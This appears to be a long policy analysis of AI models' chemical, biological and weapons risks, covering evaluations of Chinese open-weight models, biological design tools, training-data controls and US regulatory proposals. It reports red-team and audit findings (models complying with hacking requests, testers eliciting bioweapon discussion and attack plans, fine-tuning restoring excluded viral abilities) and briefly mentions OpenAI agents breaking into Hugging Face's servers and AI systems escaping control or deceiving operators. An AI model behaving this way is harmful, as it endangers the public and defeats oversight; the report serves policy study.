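| Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Attacks on browser software | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

On the olympiad problems, the five-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 has a standard error of

√(3.1² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.2 points,

so chance could explain it. The graduate-level questions no longer separate the models well, because all four answer nearly everything. Neither test concerns weapons.

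CAISI also put sensitive biology questions to the models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own.

Just Security counts five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, and an article there calls the models' safeguards consistently weak. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. The writer wants the United States to weaken China's AI developers, but the test results support his description. They matter less for weapons than they may seem to, since a determined user can remove strong safeguards as well as weak ones. A model's underlying ability is the better guide to the danger, and governments have published much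 less about that:

- CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains no test of its ability to help with weapons of any kind covered by CBRN, and no test of its chemical safeguards.
- CAISI evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot, on hacking, software, mathematics and scientific knowledge.
- The joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which NIST published in July 2026, covers only hacking.
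- UK AISI's publications up to late October 2026 include no assessment of a named Chinese model's biological abilities.

The two governments may have run such tests and kept the results secret. If the results were alarming, secrecy would do little to contain the danger, because attackers can test a downloaded model themselves. It would mainly keep the information from hospitals, DNA suppliers and other governments.

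### What Chinese companies and officials say about weapons

Tencent launched Hy4 as a hosted service on 4 November 2026 and published the weights 16 days later, with a safety evaluation card. Such a delay is useful because outsiders can test a model while the developer can still withdraw it. It would be more useful if developers invited that testing.

Tencent promised a strong emphasis on cybersecurity and biological safety when it announced Hy4. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse* reports that Tencent believes the model has a good deal of biological knowledge but is worse than the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments. BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026) adds that Tencent rated these abilities well below high-risk thresholds.

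Accounts differ on how Tencent achieved this. The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent removed training material on hacking but describes no similar step for biology. The business site Inc. Russia, however, reports that the company deliberately limited Hy4's biological skills. If Tencent only found that the model lacked these skills, and did not limit them itself, its next model could gain them through general improvement.

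Five days after the launch, news outlets reported that Vince Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, had warned that AI would soon be capable enough in biology to raise the risk of biological weapons and new pandemics. He still favours a mix of open and closed models, because open ones help defenders. A report that Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba presented at a conference in Wuzhen also identified pathogen design as a serious risk to public health. According to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, Moonshot began an internal review after outside testers got its models to discuss biological weapons, though the testers did not establish whether the answers would work.

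These companies describe the danger much as Anthropic and OpenAI do, but they have made fewer commitments about how they would respond to it. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was one of 16 companies that signed the 2024 Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework, but it was not among the 12 whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues compared at the end of 2025.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024, warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as missiles. It advises developers to exclude sensitive data on these subjects from training. This is sensible advice for a country whose leading companies publish their models' weights, because it is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model is released. But the framework is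 guidance, and it sets no measurable level of ability at which a developer should withhold a model.

Chinese policy on open models was still developing in 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems and the standards body has begun drafting rules on releasing and reusing open models. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' warnings that the rules might soon change.

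China would lose influence if it restricted open models. Developers in Japan and Singapore have built national models on Chinese ones, and the weights don't need an export licence. This gives the Chinese government a reason to regulate how developers release models while leaving most models open.

### Biological design tools

Language models learn mostly from text, while biological design tools learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce new ones. These tools are therefore of little use to a novice, but they may give a specialist ideas that no textbook contains. They also have great promise for medicine, and in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra hopes that they will speed up the search for treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

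Evo 2 is a leading example. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with scientists from Stanford and other universities and help from Nvidia. Anyone can download it. It has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data, which gives

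6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

On chips that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this would take about 1.5 million chip-hours, or about $3 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is a small sum for an AI company but a large one for a university laboratory. Active Site's trial of novices cost almost two-thirds as much, so requiring academic developers to run a comparable trial before release would stop many projects.

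The developers of Evo 2 instead chose a safeguard that placed little burden on them. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of the training data. The developers of ESM3-open, the downloadable version of the protein model ESM3, left out a large set of viral proteins. Each team chose its own exclusions, so a tool's safety depends on how its developers weighed danger against scientific value.

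It is hard to know how much these exclusions achieve. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities, but they could not tell how much of the original safeguard they had undone because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. UK AISI warned in October that further training might also reverse the filtering of protein models. An attacker would need biological data, computing power and expertise to do this, so the exclusions protect better against amateurs than against well-equipped groups.

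The rules for frontier AI mostly don't cover Evo 2 or ESM3. Company frameworks apply only to each company's own models. By the estimate above, Evo 2 was trained with about a fifth of the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk and about a fiftieth of the threshold in the three state laws. Biden's order would have covered Evo 2, but Trump revoked it a month before the model's release.

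### Controlling the most dangerous data

Since a design tool can learn only from its training data, some biosecurity researchers want to control that data. Specialists at Johns Hopkins and other universities have proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Most biological data would stay open, and restrictions would apply to a small amount that could teach a model how changes to a virus affect its ability to spread or cause disease. Approved scientists could still work with the restricted data, for example on secure computers from which they cannot take copies.

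This approach has a practical advantage over limiting computing power, because anyone with money can rent chips, but only laboratories with the right staff and equipment can produce the most worrying measurements. Scientists already accept similar controls. Large databases of human genetic information protect patients' privacy by releasing individual records only to approved researchers, and IBBIS decides who may see the sensitive data behind Microsoft's study of DNA screening.

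The proposed controls would work best on data from unpublished experiments, because many viral data are already public and nobody can retrieve the copies. Somebody would also have to classify new data quickly. In January 2020, scientists began designing vaccines within days after the new coronavirus's genome was published, and a slow review could have delayed the vaccines and led to more deaths. A sensible scheme would leave the genomes of natural outbreaks open and restrict only data from unusually revealing experiments. Governments that fund research could make these restrictions a condition of their grants, as the United States has done with DNA screening, but the condition would not cover data from privately funded or foreign laboratories.

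### The case for openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible and help defenders find weaknesses. Some signatories have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people run these models on. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, did not sign.

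Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use advanced closed models to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. It used open-weight models instead.

This argument is weaker for biology, where defenders cannot repair a weakness as quickly as they can in software. A laboratory that studies a pathogen to defend against it needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker.

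The scientific case for open models is stronger. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a company. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company might change or withdraw a model it hosts. Small laboratories and those in poorer countries can use open models without persuading Anthropic or OpenAI that they deserve access. Openness also helps safety research, because outsiders can repeat OpenAI's worst-case test on gpt-oss but not on GPT-5.

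A developer could preserve these benefits by publishing most of its models and withholding any whose capabilities in biology or chemistry pass a dangerous threshold. Scientists would lose some convenience, mainly in the fields where misuse would do the most harm.

### Who makes the four decisions

If an open-weight model has a threshold, its developer sets it. OpenAI applied its published "High" level to gpt-oss, and Tencent compared Hy4 with high-risk thresholds. The developers of Evo 2 chose a list of viruses to exclude instead of setting a level of ability. Developers also do the testing before release. Governments can test any open model without permission, but usually only after release, when their findings can no longer affect whether people get it.

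Before release, the developer chooses which data to exclude from training and trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer alone decides whether to release the model, but after that every user can decide whether to keep those protections. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face, could refuse to carry a dangerous one, which would slow its spread but would not remove existing copies.

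The new laws would change this less than their wording suggests. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025. If it doubled again in 2026, as it has every year since 2022, the company would still be far below the $500 million at which the state laws impose most of their duties. Tencent is rich enough, but Hy4 may have used too little computing power. The model activates 49 billion parameters for each token, so by the same rule of thumb Tencent would have had to train it on

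10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

to reach the states' limit. That is 340 trillion, well beyond the largest training sets that developers have disclosed. The EU's limit would require only a tenth of that amount, and the AI Act's exemptions for open models do not apply to those with systemic risk. The Commission could therefore demand a risk assessment from a Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe, but it would have little hold over one that has no European business and simply posts the weights online.

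## Proposals for government to set the danger levels

No US federal agency decides how capable an AI model must be in biology or chemistry before it counts as dangerous, whether its weights are public or private. Several proposals from autumn 2026 would give the government that decision. The most direct is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November. It would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI, place government examiners inside the leading companies, and penalise some companies that conceal serious risks. The lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of the federal proposals for compulsory rules had become law by late November.

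### A hazard scale for AI

Under the November paper, NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set the danger levels and the safeguards each level requires, and publish both within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. It is modelled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

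The nuclear categories start from something officials can weigh. The department has a threshold quantity for each radioactive material, and a building's category depends mainly on how much it holds. If there are several materials, analysts divide each amount by its threshold and add the results. A building with 60% of the threshold quantity of one material and 50% of another scores

0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1,

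which is more than 1, so the building falls into that category. Large reactors go into the top category because of their power.

Biosafety levels depend more on judgement. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) publish a manual that describes four levels of laboratory precautions. Experts choose a level by considering how easily an organism infects people, how ill it makes them, whether a treatment exists and what the laboratory plans to do with it. A virus can need stricter precautions when scientists grow it than when a hospital tests patients' samples for it.

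| | Nuclear facility | Laboratory work on a pathogen | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts rate | Amount of material, or reactor power | The organism and the planned work | Abilities inferred from tests |
| Main kinds of harm | Radiation | Infection | Many, from poisons to hacking |
| What changes the rating | New material or equipment | Different work, or new knowledge | New tools, further training or better ways of using the model |
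| Location | One site | One laboratory | Any number of copies |
| Experience of accidents | Decades | Decades | A few years, mostly of hacking |

A general-purpose model is hard to classify because no list of its abilities exists. Officials would have to infer them from tests, which cover only a sample. The same weights can also become more dangerous when someone adds a search tool or trains them further. A rating would therefore have to specify the model version, the tools it can use, and whether users can download it.

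A single level would also hide differences between weapons. In the trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, a model gave material uplift for radiological attacks but not for the other three kinds. If officials rated that model by its worst result, the developer might have to restrict help with chemistry and biology because of the radiological risk. If they averaged the results, the rating might not show that risk at all. Separate levels for each kind of weapon would avoid both mistakes. It would be better still to also separate novices from trained users, which would require a manageable eight ratings for each model.

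The paper proposes that the agencies test the levels against real incidents. They could do this for hacking, since AI agents have already broken into companies. There is no well-documented case of a CBRN attack that succeeded because of an AI model, so the CBRN levels would have to be based on trials, question sets and expert opinion.

A scale is still possible despite these difficulties, and the history of biology gives some reason to try one. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Nobody could measure the danger, but the NIH still issued rules with four levels of physical containment in June 1976. It relaxed them within a few years as the experiments proved safer than many had feared. An AI scale could also begin with rough levels, provided that someone has a duty to revise them.

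But those rules took 16 months and covered one type of experiment. In six months, federal agencies could agree on definitions and choose among existing tests, though they could not run a new laboratory trial. They could start from the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), which surveys how developers select risks and define thresholds. TC260, China's standards committee, also includes principles for grading AI risks in an appendix to its guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

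### Examiners inside the companies

The same paper proposes stationing a team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to the models and buildings, and would check during development whether the safeguards suit each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. The paper compares the examiners to the officials who supervise big banks and nuclear plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work inside arms factories.

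This analogy is better than the one behind the hazard scale because it depends on how companies behave, not on what a model is. A permanent examiner can read internal messages, follow decisions as companies make them and notice when a safeguard is off. An examiner assigned to check where Anthropic's biological filters ran would have had a good chance of finding the gap on its contractors' platforms.

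Protection against theft would be the easiest part to examine. RAND studied seven American compliance regimes in which federal agencies or industry bodies enforce common security standards, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. RAND's standards for AI developers have five levels. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the *Financial Times* reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, though Reuters could not verify this. Examiners could begin with RAND's scale while the agencies were still debating biology.

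Examiners need the power to act on what they find, as well as access. The Federal Reserve reviewed the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and concluded that its own supervisors had seen weaknesses in the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly. The November paper does not specify whether an examiner could delay a release or order a repair. Examiners can also become too friendly with the people they supervise, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant.

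In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive voluntarily committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah.

Such evaluators could start sooner than federal examiners, and companies might speak to them more freely. But they depend on the company's goodwill. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An expert panel appointed by Governor Newsom suggested in November that the state consider assigning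 auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them. This would remove much of the pressure even if the auditors stayed private.

Private evaluators without security clearances lack the secret knowledge needed to judge some answers about weapons. Private firms could check procedures while government specialists judge the most dangerous answers.

### Other plans before Congress

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader plan on 7 October (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The plan would have NIST write enforceable standards for catastrophic risks, including those from all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. NIST would also write special standards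 for open models.

Cantwell's plan is clearer about release than the November paper, but it has no legislative text. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide said that negotiators would settle enforcement later and that penalties could be civil or criminal. The aide thought private testers might suit questions such as whether an AI agent deceives its operators, but said that tests related to biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise. Earlier in the year, Cantwell co-sponsored a much milder bill that would give the government's testing centre a legal basis and have it write voluntary standards.

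Twenty organisations and five individuals had made a similar demand in a letter to the Senate on 16 September (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories, who range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, want the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, and they want independent audits to be compulsory. They leave the content of the standards to Congress and do not mention biological or chemical weapons. Their examples are AI systems that escaped human control, so a law written to satisfy them could still fail to cover a model that follows a dangerous user's instructions.

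On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which has a more definite procedure. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and after major changes. The NSA would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

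The bill would make the voluntary review in Trump's June order compulsory and extend it beyond hacking. It would also protect developers from endless delay by letting them release a model if the government misses its deadline. The NSA would therefore need enough staff to finish each review on time, because otherwise the developer could release the model without its approval. Even 60 days would be too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, so the NSA would have to rely on quicker tests.

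Other members of Congress would use different agencies. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have developers submit information to an Energy Department programme before releasing a model, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Hawley's office. The department's laboratories have more expertise in nuclear weapons than any other part of the civilian government. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicted objections to an energy agency approving AI products, and cited researchers who argue that pre-release tests cannot find every risk.

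*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes compulsory reporting of incidents after AI systems are released, modelled on nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. The proposal borrows a procedure from these fields rather than a danger scale, so it would work even if nobody could agree on danger levels.

The most far-reaching plans would license the companies themselves. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and would require federal approval before the release of high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan would also regulate company boards and bar owners of AI infrastructure from owning AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders would make companies suspend advanced work until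 a new department had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Neither plan requires a precise danger level for biology, but both would affect far more than weapons risk.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
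| November policy paper | Several federal agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | Not stated |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST | Government and independent auditors | An auditor, by withholding confirmation |
| September coalition letter | The government | Independent auditors | Not stated |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department, with the NSA and others | NSA | NSA, if it finishes in time |
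| Jayapal's charters | A new federal authority | Government testing facilities | The federal government |
| Company pledges | The company | Evaluators the company admits | The company |

RAND took a different approach in August 2026, with nine layered measures that would spread duties among companies, suppliers and governments. The attraction of layers is that no single one has to be very good. If three checks each stopped 70% of attackers and worked independently, together they would stop

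1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%.

Real checks are rarely fully independent, and spreading the duties can let each party assume that another will catch the problem. But when officials have put a model at the wrong danger level, a layered system still offers some protection, while a system based on a single rating offers none.

### Making companies pay

A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful even if no official has set a threshold. The November paper uses liability to create this incentive, but its detailed proposals cover only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents to the government, and could face penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly disregarded warning signs or misrepresented what their systems can do. The paper's introduction promises consequences for any company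 that hides known risks, but the paper proposes no specific penalty for the maker of a public chatbot that helps a novice with a nerve agent.

The paper objects that legal protections for makers of military equipment can also shield AI companies. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a contractor is generally not liable for a faulty design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. A company that hid a known danger should therefore already lose this protection, so the paper's proposal would make more difference for companies that ignored warning signs. A related bill, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand in June, would make clear which official is accountable when the military uses AI for tasks such as nuclear missions (Defense One, 2026).

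A company that is punished only for hiding what it knows has a reason not to investigate. Penalties for concealment therefore work best alongside compulsory tests, which prevent the company from staying ignorant.

Other proposals would cover ordinary products. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released a draft bill in October that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a draft by Senate negotiators included a duty of care for AI companies. California is already suing OpenAI under existing law over cyberattacks by the company's agents, alleging that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026).

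Lawsuits would be a weaker deterrent for biological weapons than for hacking. Investigators can often trace a cyberattack to the agent that carried it out, but the victims of an outbreak might never learn that a chatbot had helped cause it. The damage could also be far more than a company can pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, eight times the $2 trillion valuation that investors may give Anthropic.

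American law requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any plant. In return, it limits how much they owe. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safeguards, though a low limit would leave the public to pay for the worst disasters.

Hazard levels and liability would support each other. The November paper points out that courts now have little guidance on what a careful developer should do. If an official level required two filters and a company used one, a judge would have a clear standard to apply. But companies would probably argue that meeting the official standard should protect them from lawsuits, which would make an outdated standard worse than none.

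### Can the government do it?

Opponents of compulsory levels argue that the government lacks the ability to set them, that politicians would misuse them, that medical research would suffer, and that the danger is too uncertain to justify these harms.

The evidence for the first premise is good. The testing centre has a tiny budget and no permanent head, and much of the science has yet to be done. In June comments on another blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's main requirements relied on test methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". A law could set a deadline for having both in place but could not guarantee that it would be met.

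The lack of money is easier to fix than the lack of methods. Ten examiners at each of five companies, at $300,000 a year each including overheads, would cost $15 million a year. That is one and a half times the testing centre's budget but trivial for the companies, which could pay through fees, as nuclear plants do for their regulator. The government already employs many of the necessary specialists in its weapons laboratories. One way to bring such people in is to use federally funded research centres as assessors, as Mingyan Liu proposes in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The lack of methods is a reason to start with provisional levels and security checks, and to postpone any rule that would ban a model based on one test.

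Dean Ball, who helped to draft Trump's AI Action Plan, argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing body could not cover such a wide range of risks, would face pressure from both industry and its opponents, and would concentrate too much power. He also opposes leaving AI unregulated, and wants private organisations to do much of the work of verifying safety claims. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which concerns the automation of AI research, Fist, Khan and colleagues also warn against creating a regulator that is likely to be misused.

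This worry is reasonable, given how the administration treated Anthropic and the testing centre's director in 2026. The November paper would limit examiners to national security, but that is weak protection, because the government also cited national security to justify its action against Anthropic. However, officials did all this without any danger levels in place. Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would give a company more protection against a hostile president than it has now. Ball's objection is much stronger against a licence for all advanced AI than against a published danger level for biological and chemical weapons.

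Government danger levels would hinder medical research. Officials may set them too strictly, because they would probably lose their jobs if they allowed a disaster, but few people would blame them for delaying an undiscovered treatment. However, companies already deny many biologists access to their best models, under rules the companies can change at will. A public system could publish its conditions for access and let rejected laboratories appeal. Biosafety levels similarly permit dangerous research under stated precautions. A review of 30 or 60 days would delay only the newest model, and scientists could keep using the previous one.

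The remaining premise is that nobody knows how large the danger is, and neither the forecasts nor the trial of novices has settled the question. This uncertainty is a strong argument against permanent bans but a weak one against compulsory testing, which would reduce it. If the danger proves small, most models should fall into the low levels, and their developers would have to do little beyond the tests. Officials can relax a precaution, as the NIH did with its rules for DNA experiments, although the scientists who pressed for that had more influence over the NIH than they would have over the NSA.

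### Prospects in the new Congress

In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, obtained usable attack plans with help from Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The plans concerned explosives and the power grid, not CBRN weapons, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

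The four companies described their work to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused many requests and asked where details in the plans had come from. Anthropic replied that there were too few trials for statistical significance or comparisons between products, and the GAO agreed. The investigators used outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots, so the result cannot be used to measure how much the chatbots added. It is better evidence for compulsory outside tests of safeguards than for any particular hazard level. When the report came out on 18 November, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the audit, said that Congress must quickly pass a law on AI safety. She is about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and has promised an early hearing.

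Hassan's party, the Democrats, will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable and names Hawley among several Republican senators who have pressed for action (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder. If everyone votes, it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

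Trump would probably veto any strict bill. He has encouraged companies to police themselves and resists measures that might slow the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican who has led the Senate Commerce Committee, still hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", as quoted in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The same report describes a proposal for a new Senate committee on AI, which could speed up the work or start a long argument over who controls it.

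Republicans may vote for a federal law only if it overrides state AI laws. The Senate negotiators' draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state rules on AI. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a critique of Cantwell's plan from the libertarian Cato Institute, insists that a federal law must replace the patchwork of state laws. The September coalition instead wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Giving up the Illinois audits could be a good exchange for a federal power to block dangerous models, but it would not be for another voluntary standard.

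The American AI Security Act will lapse in January with the present Congress's other unfinished bills. Wiblin suggests attaching AI measures to must-pass bills. The annual defence bill is the obvious candidate, and Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill in January 2021. The bill could easily include the November paper's rules for military AI and an order for federal agencies to publish hazard levels. Requiring companies to obey those levels would be harder to include.
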